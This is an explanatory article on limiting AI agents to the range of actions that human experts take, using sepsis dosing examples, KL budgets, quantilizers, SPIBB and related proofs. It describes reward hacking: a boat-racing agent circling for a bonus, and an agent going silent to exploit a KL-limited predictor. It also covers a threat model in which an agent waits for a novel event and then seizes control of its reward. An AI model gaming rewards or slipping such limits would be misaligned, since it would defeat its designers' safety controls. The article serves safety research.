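# Using the spread of expert disagreement to limit what an AI agent may do

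## The proposal and the terms needed to assess it

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action, and then must respond to the situation that follows. Some agents recommend drug doses, while others steer robots or answer questions. One proposal is to let such an agent take only actions that some competent human expert would take in the same situation.

Experts often disagree, so the rule often allows the agent more than one action. If ten engineers would handle a fault in four different ways, the agent may choose any of the four. The *expert spread* is the distribution of actions that qualified experts take or recommend in the same situation. The *permitted set* is the set of actions a rule allows an agent to take in a given situation. The proposal is a family of rules for deriving the permitted set from the expert spread.

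Versions of this proposal exist in separate fields. In AI safety, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analysed a common practice in which designers choose a pattern of behaviour they trust and penalise the agent for departing from it. In medicine, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues explained in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they had restricted the AI Clinician, their system for recommending treatments, to decisions that human clinicians made relatively often. They wanted it to choose the best of these decisions, not to copy the average doctor.

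### Agents, policies and recorded decisions

Many of the methods come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of actions. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail, to explain its terms. They divided the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients into four-hour steps.

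The *state* is a summary of the patient at one step, drawn from 47 items such as vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. The *action* is the dose of intravenous fluid and the dose of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) given at that step. They divided each dose into five levels (none, plus four quarters of the range that physicians gave), which makes 25 possible actions. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. It was zero until the last step, then positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died.

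A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A doctor's habits and a finished program both amount to policies. The learner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over all steps, so a treatment that looks worse in the first four hours can still be chosen if more patients survive in the end.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program finds this policy by trying actions and observing what happens. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning the best policy possible from a fixed collection of recorded states, actions and rewards, with no further contact with the world (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The policy that produced the records is called the *behaviour policy*. In a hospital database, it combines the choices of every clinician whose patients are in the data.

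Researchers estimate expert disagreement by pooling data from similar patients, because no database contains a hundred doctors independently treating the same patient. Each patient received one course of treatment, so researchers group roughly similar patients into states and count how often each action occurs within a group. If the grouping misses something that doctors could see at the bedside, part of the apparent disagreement is just doctors responding sensibly to different patients. The choice of grouping also greatly affects what a program learns. Gottesman and colleagues sorted their patients into 100 groups, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The treatments the program learned to recommend matched those from the first run only about 26% of the time.

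### Why experts' behaviour is an attractive limit

Trial and error on patients would injure some of them. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a partly trained policy, and think clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained one. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same reason for the field's reliance on old records.

A program that learns from records alone can still make bad recommendations, though. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Most such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The data held almost no examples of equally sick patients who went untreated, so the program rated that option above treatments with poor recorded outcomes. A limit taken from experts blocks this mistake,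 because the agent may not withhold treatment from such a patient if hardly any doctor would.

The other difficulty is that nobody can write down a complete definition of harm. A reward scores only what its designers thought to include. Zhao points out that a reward for short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge, and that survival, which matters more, is a sparse signal. The problem also arises outside medicine. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites a program trained on a boat-racing game that maximised its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same bonus repeatedly instead of finishing the race. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes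 a crash.

Skilled people avoid many harms that nobody has listed. A doctor doesn't need a written rule against sending home a patient who is too weak to stand. An agent that stays within the range of what skilled doctors do should end up following some of these unwritten rules.

Carey stated explicitly that this hope depends on the human demonstrations adequately showing any required behaviour that the designers leave out of the written goal. Cohen and colleagues similarly qualify the word "trusted". They assume only that the trusted people avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that they are right about everything. The argument therefore gives no protection against harms the experts themselves commit.

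Cohen and colleagues accept that a limit of this kind also gives up the best available policies in order to avoid catastrophic ones. Levine and colleagues observe that the purpose of offline learning is to act differently from the recorded behaviour, and presumably better. A very tight limit leaves an agent little room to do so.

### One patient and five doses

Suppose that 100 qualified clinicians each assess the same patient with sepsis, from the same information, and each chooses a vasopressor dose.

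| Vasopressor dose | Clinicians who choose it | Does the full-range rule permit it? | Does a rule requiring at least five users permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Low | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| High | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Very high | 1 | Yes | No |

The five levels follow the division Gottesman and colleagues used, but the counts are invented. In the intensive-care records behind *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time, although that figure covers many patients rather than one patient seen by many doctors.

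However, wide disagreement over a single patient is realistic. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians worked through the same six simulated cases and prescribed widely varying doses despite having identical information. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes sepsis treatment as a problem with no clear optimal solution, despite decades of research and international guidelines.

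The full-range rule is the literal version of the proposal. A dose is allowed if even one competent expert chose it, so the agent may choose any of the five. But the one clinician who chose the very high dose may have misread the chart. The range can also grow but never shrink as more people answer, and among 1,000 clinicians, somebody will probably choose an even stranger dose.

A rule that a dose must have at least five users permits four doses and excludes the very high one. This guards against one clinician's mistake, but it also overrules a lone clinician who happened to be right. The exact cut-off is a judgement call, and raising it to more than five users would exclude the high dose too.

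Neither rule tells the agent which permitted dose to choose. The agent chooses based on the reward, which can lead it to give every patient a dose that experts rarely use. Suppose it concludes that the high dose is best for every patient of this kind. Clinicians would give that dose to about 5 in 100 such patients, while the agent would give it to all 100 without ever leaving the permitted set.

Real AI systems sometimes choose actions that few experts take. Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of 750 patient states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the action the AI Clinician chose. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had taken it.

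Some methods therefore limit how often the agent takes each action, either in addition to a list of allowed actions or instead of one. They measure and limit how far the agent departs from a trusted policy, called the *reference policy*. When the reference is the behaviour policy, the technique is called *behaviour regularization*. A list of allowed actions corresponds more closely to the *support* of the behaviour policy, meaning the actions it takes with more than negligible probability.

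### What experts do, what they accept and what is safe

Three sets of actions are easily confused: those that experts take, those that experts judge acceptable when asked, and those that are in fact safe for the patient. A limit is meant to keep the agent within the third set, but nobody can identify that set directly before the outcome is known, so the proposal uses experts' practice or stated judgement as a stand-in.

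Practice and judgement can differ because people tolerate choices they would not make. In the five-dose example, many of the 50 clinicians who gave no vasopressor might accept a colleague giving a low dose. To allow for this, Festor and colleagues' simulation study asked physicians whether they agreed with a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, and separately whether they would stop it if it were about to reach the patient automatically. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the recommendations that the researchers had designed to be unsafe, and 29% of those designed to be safe. So if a permitted set is built from judgements, someone must also set a cut-off for how many objections rule an action out. The labels "safe" and "unsafe" were also expert opinion. The researchers acknowledge that sepsis treatment has no ground truth to check them against, and that an unusually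 high or low dose might be right for some patients.

Experts also do things that experts judge hazardous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four dangerous treatment decisions in sepsis, then looked for them in intensive-care records. Clinicians had made one of the four in about 2.2% of 984,269 decision points. The overall figure is low partly because some of the situations are rare. In the 29,089 decision points where the patient's blood pressure was very low, clinicians gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid 53.7% of the time. A permitted set based on how often clinicians make each decision would include that one, even if the rule required a majority.

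The 53.7% figure shows that a limit taken from records and a limit taken from stated judgement can conflict over the most common action in a situation, not just over rare ones. It is not a count of errors, because the records may omit a clinician's reasons, the threshold for low blood pressure is disputed, and clinicians were more likely to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well.

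Some methods assume an answer to the question. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee on how much risk a new policy adds, but its method starts from a reference policy that the user already knows to be safe. Nothing guarantees that the decisions in hospital records were safe. Zhao similarly notes that when offline algorithms stay close to their data, this caution is evidence about their statistical behaviour but does not certify clinical safety.

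### Two kinds of failure, and the error that experts share

A permitted set can fail by containing harmful actions or by leaving out the best one. In the example, if the high dose would injure the patient, both rules permit a harmful action. If only the very high dose would save the patient, the rule requiring five users excludes the best action. Both rules exclude the best treatment if it is a drug that none of the 100 clinicians uses.

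The second failure is harder to notice. Harm from a permitted action eventually shows up in patients' outcomes if someone monitors them, but an action that nobody takes has no outcomes to monitor. Levine and colleagues note that a program may be unable to discover highly rewarding behaviour when the recorded data contain no examples of it.

Requiring more users is a cautious way to treat rare actions, but it removes good ones as well as bad. A minimum of 10 users leaves three vasopressor doses (none, low and medium), while a minimum of 30 leaves only the option of giving no vasopressor. If this patient urgently needs a vasopressor, the strictest rule is the worst, because it makes the agent withhold the drug every time.

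Whether the spread is a good guide depends on why the experts differ. They may differ without any of them being wrong, since two doses may work equally well. Other differences come from random errors. If the medium dose is best and each clinician misjudges it independently, their choices will scatter on both sides of it, and a larger sample of clinicians will give a more precise estimate of the best dose.

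A *shared error* is a mistake that most experts make in the same direction, so their disagreement does not reveal it. Suppose again that the medium dose is best, but that all 100 clinicians had the same training, which taught them to hold vasopressors back. They would still disagree, but around a dose that is too low. The counts in the table are consistent with this, since 78 clinicians gave too little and 6 gave too much. But they are equally consistent with the patient needing no vasopressor and half the clinicians overtreating, and we cannot tell from the five counts which is true. The spread measures how far the experts are from each other, not from the right answer, and adding another 1,000 clinicians with the same training would only reproduce the same proportions.

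The proposal can still work when most experts share an error. In the first story, 16 clinicians gave the medium dose despite their training, so both rules permit it. An agent with good evidence about outcomes could choose that dose and do better than most of the clinicians it learned from. The proposal fails when too few experts avoid the error for the right action to clear the cut-off, or when the evidence about outcomes is too poor for the agent to identify the right action among the permitted ones.

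## What can be proved about an agent kept close to expert behaviour

An offline learner has the least evidence about the actions that experts rarely take, and it tends to overrate them. Suppose 100 similar patients were treated in the proportions of the five-dose example, and each had a 70% chance of surviving whichever dose they got. Among the 50 patients who got no vasopressor, the recorded survival rate will be close to 70%. Only one patient got the very high dose, so its recorded survival rate is either 0% or 100%, and 100% is more likely. A program that picks the dose with the best record will probably recommend the very high dose for everybody.

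Treatment over several steps makes this worse. The program learns a *value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. The standard method estimates this value by adding the reward at the current step to the value of the best-looking action at the next step. If one of the next step's values is far too high, that action looks best, and its error carries back to the current step, then to the step before.

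Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They note that the estimates don't have to be too high on average to mislead the program, because it takes the maximum and so picks out the ones that are too high. A program that can act in the world corrects an overestimate when it tries the action and gets a poor result, but an offline program never tries the action and so never corrects the estimate.

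They showed the effect with a simulated hopping robot. One agent learned by controlling the robot, while another learned at the same time from the same records without controlling it. The second agent did much worse in every trial. Another agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour, but it soon turned to actions the expert would not take and failed at the task.

### Three kinds of limit

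That paper proposes batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which lets the program consider only actions that resemble recorded ones. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple version for tasks with a fixed list of actions. The program learns to predict how often the behaviour policy takes each action in a state, then divides each frequency by that of the most common action. It keeps only the actions whose ratio is above a threshold and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It applies the same restriction when it estimates the value of later steps, which stops the error from spreading to the estimates for earlier steps. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 moves the program from ordinary Q-learning to imitation.

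Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a batch-constrained learner does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the records. The proof assumes that the number of states is finite and that an action always has the same result in a given state. Patients can respond differently to the same dose, so the proof does not apply to medicine.

Another common limit uses KL divergence. Write b(a) for the probability that experts take action a in some state, and π(a) for the probability that the agent takes it. The KL divergence of the agent from the experts is the sum, over all actions, of

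π(a) × log( π(a) / b(a) ).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in *nats*. It is zero if the agent acts exactly as the experts do, and infinite if the agent ever takes an action they never take. Designers either subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, as a penalty, or set a budget that the agent may not exceed.

If the agent always takes the same action a, then π(a) is 1, the other terms vanish, and the divergence is −log b(a). A budget of ε nats therefore lets the agent always take a only if b(a) is at least exp(−ε), which is about 13.5% for a budget of 2 nats.

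| Vasopressor dose | Share of clinicians | Share relative to the commonest dose | Cost in nats of always giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Low | 28% | 0.56 | 1.27 |
| Medium | 16% | 0.32 | 1.83 |
| High | 5% | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Very high | 1% | 0.02 | 4.61 |

The budget of 2 nats permits three doses (none, low and medium). A relative-frequency threshold of 0.3 happens to permit the same three.

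In a state where 97 of 100 clinicians choose the same action, always taking that action uses 0.03 nats of the budget. At most 3 clinicians choose any given alternative, so always taking that alternative would use at least 3.5 nats, and the budget allows only the majority's choice.

The agent's freedom thus grows with the experts' disagreement. This is by design, and it makes sense if disagreement means that nobody knows the best action. But some experts only appear to disagree because the records omit details, so the agent can gain the most freedom where it has the least information.

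With a KL budget, the growth also stops at some point. If experts divide evenly among eight actions, a budget of 2 nats does not let the agent always choose the same one. A relative-frequency threshold does not prevent this, because eight equally common actions all have a ratio of 1.

A KL budget is also looser than the table suggests, because the agent can mix actions. With a budget of 2 nats, it cannot give the high dose to every patient, but it can give it to about 82% of them if it treats the rest in the proportions the clinicians used. It can give the very high dose, which one clinician in 100 chose, to about 58% of patients in the same way.

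A support constraint is even looser about frequency. Like the rule requiring at least five users, it excludes the very high dose but lets the agent give the high dose to everyone. It suits a designer who distrusts the data on very rare actions but accepts an agent that always does what only a minority of experts do.

Simpler measures of distance can be much worse. Suppose the designer only requires that the agent's probabilities differ from the experts' by no more than ten percentage points in total. The agent can then put all ten points on an action that no expert would ever take. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a limit of this kind, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely. That is a poor property if designers set the limit because they do not trust the reward.

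### A bound on harm in one decision

Limiting the ratio between the agent's frequencies and the experts' gives a direct guarantee about harm. Suppose that the agent never takes any action more than B times as often as the experts do, so that π(a) ≤ B × b(a) for every action. Let h(a) be the expected harm from action a, which may be zero but not negative. Then

agent's expected harm = sum of π(a) × h(a) ≤ B × sum of b(a) × h(a) = B × experts' expected harm.

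Using this bound does not require knowing h, because it holds for every kind of harm at once, including kinds the designers never thought of. That makes it the most precise version of the hope that an agent will avoid unlisted harms by staying close to what skilled people do.

Suppose the very high dose kills half the patients who get it and the other doses do no harm. Clinicians then kill 0.5% of patients, and an agent with B = 2 kills at most 1%. The agent with a KL budget of 2 nats could kill 29%, because it may give the very high dose to 58% of patients.

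The bound limits how much an agent can amplify experts' mistakes, so it is useful only if experts rarely cause the harm in question. Suppose instead that half the clinicians withhold the drug, and this kills 40% of the patients who go without it. The clinicians' death rate from this error is then 20%. With B = 10, the bound allows the agent a rate of up to 200%, which rules nothing out. Even an agent that copies the clinicians perfectly, with B = 1, has a death rate of 20%.

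### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) is the best-known agent built on this bound. It takes a distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, ranks the actions by expected reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.

Suppose an agent ranks the high dose first and the medium dose second, and that q is 0.1. Of every 100 clinicians, 5 gave the high dose and 16 gave the medium dose, so the top tenth of their choices consists of all 5 high doses and 5 of the medium doses. The agent therefore gives each dose half the time. It gives the high dose ten times as often as clinicians do, and no dose exceeds that ratio, so B equals 1/q. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the original distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times.

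For a given B, a quantilizer also earns the highest expected reward. The best strategy under a cap on each action's probability is to take the best action as often as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1, and a quantilizer does this.

Carey restated the guarantee for cases where the written reward leaves something out. If the demonstrators' average loss from the missing part is at most k, the quantilizer's is at most k/q. If an agent sometimes takes an action the demonstrators never take, its worst-case loss has no limit. Carey pointed out that programs that maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations can take such actions, since a large enough reward can outweigh the dissimilarity.

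The guarantee holds only if the missing part consists entirely of harms. Suppose the high dose has a hidden harm of 16 units and the medium dose a hidden benefit of 5 units. The clinicians' average hidden effect is zero, because the harm from the high dose (5% of 16) equals the benefit from the medium dose (16% of 5). The guarantee would then limit the quantilizer's average hidden harm to ten times zero, which is zero, but a quantilizer that splits its choices evenly between the two doses does 5.5 units of hidden harm on average. Carey showed that if the missing part can be any mixture of benefits and harms, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

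Carey tested quantilizers in two simple control tasks and a pinball game. They beat ordinary reward maximisers in all three. They did clearly better than plain imitation in only one task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two.

The online essay *When to use quantilization* explains the intuition behind the limit on the demonstrators' loss, which is that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. This is reasonable for mistakes that people know they make. But experts do not recognise a shared error as a mistake, so they will commit it often and fail to penalise it in the reward.

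### Many decisions in a row

The ratio bound covers one decision, and the factor can multiply over a series of decisions. Suppose three high doses in a row injure a patient, but one or two do not. If clinicians choose the high dose 5% of the time, independently at each step, they give three in a row to 1 patient in 8,000. An agent with B = 10 can choose it 50% of the time, and then gives three in a row to 1 patient in 8, which is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as often.

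The probability of a whole course of treatment is the product of the probabilities of each action and each response by the patient. The patient's responses have the same probabilities whoever chooses the dose, so they cancel when we divide the agent's probability by the experts'. This leaves one ratio per step, each at most B, so over T steps the factor is at most B^T. A three-day stay has 18 four-hour steps, so even with B = 2 the bound is 262,144.

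This is a worst case. If each dose caused harm separately, without affecting what happened next, the total harm would stay within B times the experts' total. The multiplication arises when the agent leads patients into states that the experts seldom reach, or when harm requires several unusual actions in sequence.

A designer can avoid the multiplication by applying the limit to the whole course of treatment. But a total factor of 10 over 18 steps allows an average factor of only about 1.14 per step, so at most steps the agent must act almost exactly as the experts do.

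Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, explain a further difficulty with applying the quantilizer idea to whole policies. If one state has a falsely high reward and there are many ways to reach it, the top-ranked policies may all lead to that state, in which case choosing randomly among them gives no protection. Their version of the quantilizer requires the candidate policies to earn their reward in different states, but they consider it unsuitable for practical use. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions under an assumption about how costs at different steps relate to one another, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the resulting policy.

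### Copying experts where the data are thin

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) base their limit on how many times each action appears in the records, instead of limiting the ratio. Their approach is known as SPIBB.

The user sets a minimum count N. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, the agent copies the experts' probability of taking it. The agent adds up the probability that experts gave to all the other actions and puts that total on whichever of them has the highest estimated value.

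Suppose the records contain the 100 patients of the five-dose example, and N is 10. The high and very high doses are too rare to evaluate, so the agent gives them 5% and 1% of the time, as clinicians did. The other 94% of the time, it gives whichever of the three common doses seems best.

An agent trained with SPIBB keeps giving rare doses that nobody can evaluate, which BCQ would exclude, because SPIBB is meant to guarantee that the agent does about as well as the experts. A rare dose may save certain patients, so an agent that dropped it could do worse. If the agent gives the dose exactly as often as clinicians do, its unknown effect largely cancels out when the two are compared. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may take rare actions less often than the experts, but never more often. It loses the guarantee, although in their experiments it was even safer than the original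 and usually performed better.

The promise has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected total reward is no more than ζ below that of the experts, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) × log( 2SA × 2^S / δ ) ) − estimated gain.

V is the largest possible total reward, S is the number of states, and A is the number of actions. The discount factor γ, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy appears to be in the records. Raising N shrinks the margin of error but leaves the agent fewer actions to improve.

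The formula requires a great deal of data. Gottesman and colleagues used 100 patient groups and 25 possible treatments for sepsis. With those numbers, a discount factor of 0.95 and a 5% chance of failure, N would have to be about 100 million to reduce the margin of error (the part before the minus sign) to a tenth of V. That is far more data than any hospital database contains. The proof explains why the method is sensible, but it cannot be used to certify a treatment policy learned from a realistic number of records.

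However, the amount of data required does not grow exponentially with the number of steps. Laroche and colleagues note that for a fixed V, the margin grows only in proportion to the planning horizon. They contrast this with methods that reweight recorded outcomes by the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old ones, which need exponentially more data as the horizon grows because the ratios multiply, as in the three-dose example.

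SPIBB as first published also requires the experts' probabilities, which hospital records do not state. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate them by counting and prove that the guarantee still holds, with an extra margin of error that shrinks as more treatment courses are recorded.

The all-or-nothing threshold is also crude, since an action with 9 records is not very different from one with 10. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces it with a budget for each state. Every change in an action's probability uses some of the budget, and changes to less certain actions use more. Under the paper's measure of uncertainty, a given change to the high dose (5 records) uses about three times as much of the budget as the same change to no vasopressor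 (50 records). In the paper's experiments, this softer rule did better than the original on safety and average performance.

### A wrong reward leaves no trace in the records

SPIBB's guarantee covers only the reward in the records. It can hold even while patients suffer a harm that the reward leaves out, such as disability among survivors.

More data of the same kind will not expose the problem. Everitt and colleagues proved this by pairing up possible worlds. Each state has a true score between 0 and 1, which is r in one world and 1 − r in the other, but the second world's measurements are distorted so that the agent observes the same numbers in both. Everything the agent sees has the same probability in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both, and whatever score it gains in one it loses in the other. Unless designers can rule out some forms of distortion, no learning method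 can do well in both worlds.

In practice, designers can rule out most distortions. For example, a survival record is unlikely to show the reverse of what happened. The proof matters most for errors that the experts share. If doctors wrongly believe that a certain blood pressure is a sign of recovery, and the reward counts patients who reach it, the demonstrations and the reward contain the same error. The agent will become better than the doctors at producing that blood pressure, and every figure in the records will show an improvement.

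Information from outside the distorted measurement does help. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a robot whose reward sensor fails in the shower and gives the maximum reading. The robot cannot detect the failure while standing in the shower, but it could ask a person in the kitchen. In medicine, a long-term follow-up by people who had no part in the treatment might provide this kind of outside information.

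They also found that a quantilizer can limit the damage if false rewards are rare. In their simplest setting, an agent picks a state at random from those with high observed reward and stays in it. If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards, its average loss is at most about 6% of the maximum reward per step, whereas ordinary agents can lose nearly all of it. This result holds only if the agent can stay in any state it chooses and genuine high rewards are common. It also does not help with a shared error that affects a large part of practice.

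### Combining safe behaviour

Experts may also differ because they want different things, even though they all respect the same safety limits. Drivers take different routes at different speeds, but nearly all avoid collisions. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, show how an agent can use such differences without knowing the drivers' goals or the limits.

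They describe each driver's policy by its expected totals of certain *features*, such as minutes spent close to another car and minutes above the speed limit. They assume that every demonstrated policy is safe and that each cost is a weighted sum of the features. The weights and the maximum permitted cost can be unknown.

Suppose one driver averages 8 minutes close to other cars and 2 minutes above the speed limit, and another averages 2 and 6. A policy that averages 5 and 4 is halfway between them. Whatever weights the cost gives to these two behaviours, the policy's cost is the average of the two drivers' costs, so if both are below the maximum, so is the policy's. The same argument works for any weighted average of any number of drivers. These averages form the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, and every policy in it is safe.

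Lindner and colleagues also proved that nobody can safely enlarge this set without more information, because any policy outside it would break some possible combination of safety limits that all the demonstrators obey. If the demonstrators are nearly optimal for a wide enough variety of goals, the agent's expected loss compared with the best safe policy falls to zero as the number of demonstrators grows.

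The theorem applies to averages of whole policies, not to averages of single actions. Suppose one driver passes an obstacle a metre to the left and another passes it a metre to the right. Both are safe. The theorem applies to an agent that goes left half the time and right half the time, but not to one that takes the average position and hits the obstacle.

The choice of features determines whether the mathematics can distinguish driving down the middle from going left half the time and right half the time. If the only feature is the average distance from the centre line, with left negative and right positive, the two have the same features. The risk of collision is not a weighted sum of that feature, so the assumption fails and the theorem does not apply. If the features count how often the car occupies each part of the road, the middle policy differs from both drivers and falls outside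 the hull. Lindner and colleagues note that when there are finitely many states and actions, a designer can always satisfy the assumption by counting visits to each state-action combination, but then the agent can only recombine what some expert has done.

The same caution applies to doses. Permitting every dose between the lowest and highest that experts use may often be reasonable for a single drug, but it is riskier for two treatments given together. If one doctor relies on fluid and another on a vasopressor, a patient who gets half of each dose may get too little of both.

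The proof depends heavily on the assumption that every demonstration is safe. A five-user rule can filter out one reckless clinician, but in this method a single unsafe demonstrator enlarges the permitted set. If all the demonstrators share an unsafe habit, the set contains it by construction.

### When the reference is only a prediction

Apart from the version of SPIBB with estimated probabilities, the arguments so far treat the experts' behaviour as known. In practice a designer usually has only a model that predicts it, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL limit then doesn't give the protection it seems to.

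In their simplest example, trusted people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The model is still a good imitation by the usual measure. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

Good prediction requires errors of this kind. In an unfamiliar situation, a predictor has too little evidence to determine what people would do, so it must assign some probability to many actions. An agent that seeks reward can then choose the high-reward actions among them.

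Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that treats every possible computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that describes people well, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some new event happens and then pursues maximum reward. Past data fit both programs equally well because the event has never happened, so the predictor must give the second program some weight, and the shorter the extra instructions, the more weight it gets. An agent can wait for the event and then switch to pursuing reward, which increases its KL divergence from the predictor by an amount that depends mainly on the length of those instructions.

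Collecting more demonstrations barely helps. Some simple events that had never happened before will occur in the new demonstrations, but the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

Real models are not ideal predictors, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, with Mixtral writing the student's, and rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. With 10 nats, the agent moved part of the way towards the same behaviour.

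Most of the divergence came at the start. Once the conversation had fallen silent, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves like this. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teacher above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, so a low average divergence per word is not reassuring.

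The experiment confirms that an agent can easily steer a predictor into simple behaviour that people would not show, but not that this behaviour will be dangerous. The failure in the experiment was only silence, while the theorem's more alarming cases involve an agent that can recognise and carry out a plan to take control of its own reward.

They propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps a set of plausible models of the experts and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose one model of the clinicians predicts 50%, 28%, 16%, 5% and 1% for the five doses, and another predicts 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% and 0%. The lowest figures are 50%, 28%, 10%, 0% and 0%, which add up to 88%. The agent asks a human for help the remaining 12% of the time.

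If the true description of the experts is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the experts do. An agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the experts. Requests for help also become rare over time.

This repairs the proof but doesn't yet give a practical method. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no good way to approximate it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step in the right direction, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The imitator also inherits any error the experts really make, because it is pessimistic about what they would do, not about whether they are right.

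### When a few rewards are wildly wrong

Even a perfectly known reference may not be enough if the reward has large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the measured reward as the true value plus an error, and study what happens when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not extremely rare.

Suppose an agent copies the reference policy except in 1 case in 100,000, when it produces an outcome with a measured reward of 1 million. Its average reward rises by about 10. Its KL divergence from the reference policy depends on how rare such outcomes are under that policy. The divergence is only about 0.00015 nats if the reference policy's chance of a reward above t is 1 in t squared, but about 10 nats if that chance falls exponentially with t.

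When the errors are heavy-tailed, the agent can repeat this with rarer and larger errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that it can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is not also heavy-tailed, such an agent achieves no more true value than the reference policy. The word "catastrophic" in the paper's title refers to this total loss of benefit, which need not be a disaster.

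A limit on the likelihood ratio prevents this particular trick. In the example, the agent raises the frequency of the extreme outcome from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100,000, a ratio of 10 million. If the limit B is 10 and rewards are never negative, the agent's average reward cannot exceed 10 times the reference policy's.

But the ratio limit does not make the reward informative. Kwa and colleagues also studied selecting outcomes above a reward threshold, which is close to what a quantilizer does with a very small q. If the errors are independent of the true value and their tail is heavy enough, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outcomes falls back to that of the reference policy, because the selection picks out large errors rather than high true value.

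The opposite holds when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. If the true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the true value rise without limit. The researchers doubt that errors are independent in practice, since whatever makes a reward wrong is often related to what makes an outcome good or bad.

They tested two reward models, programs that score the output of language models, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. Using the best result 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are encouraging for those two models, but the distribution of the scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of the errors.

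A designer can rule out the problem by using a reward with a fixed maximum. The sepsis reward already has one, since a patient either survives or dies. The problem is a greater concern for rewards with no fixed maximum, such as profit, where one faulty record can outweigh thousands of correct ones.

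## Conformal prediction and the guarantees it gives

Every limit described so far contains a number that the designer has to choose, such as a minimum of five users or a budget of 2 nats. The designer has little to guide that choice, because a nat does not correspond to any particular amount of harm. In conformal prediction, the designer instead chooses an acceptable error rate, and past cases determine the cut-off.

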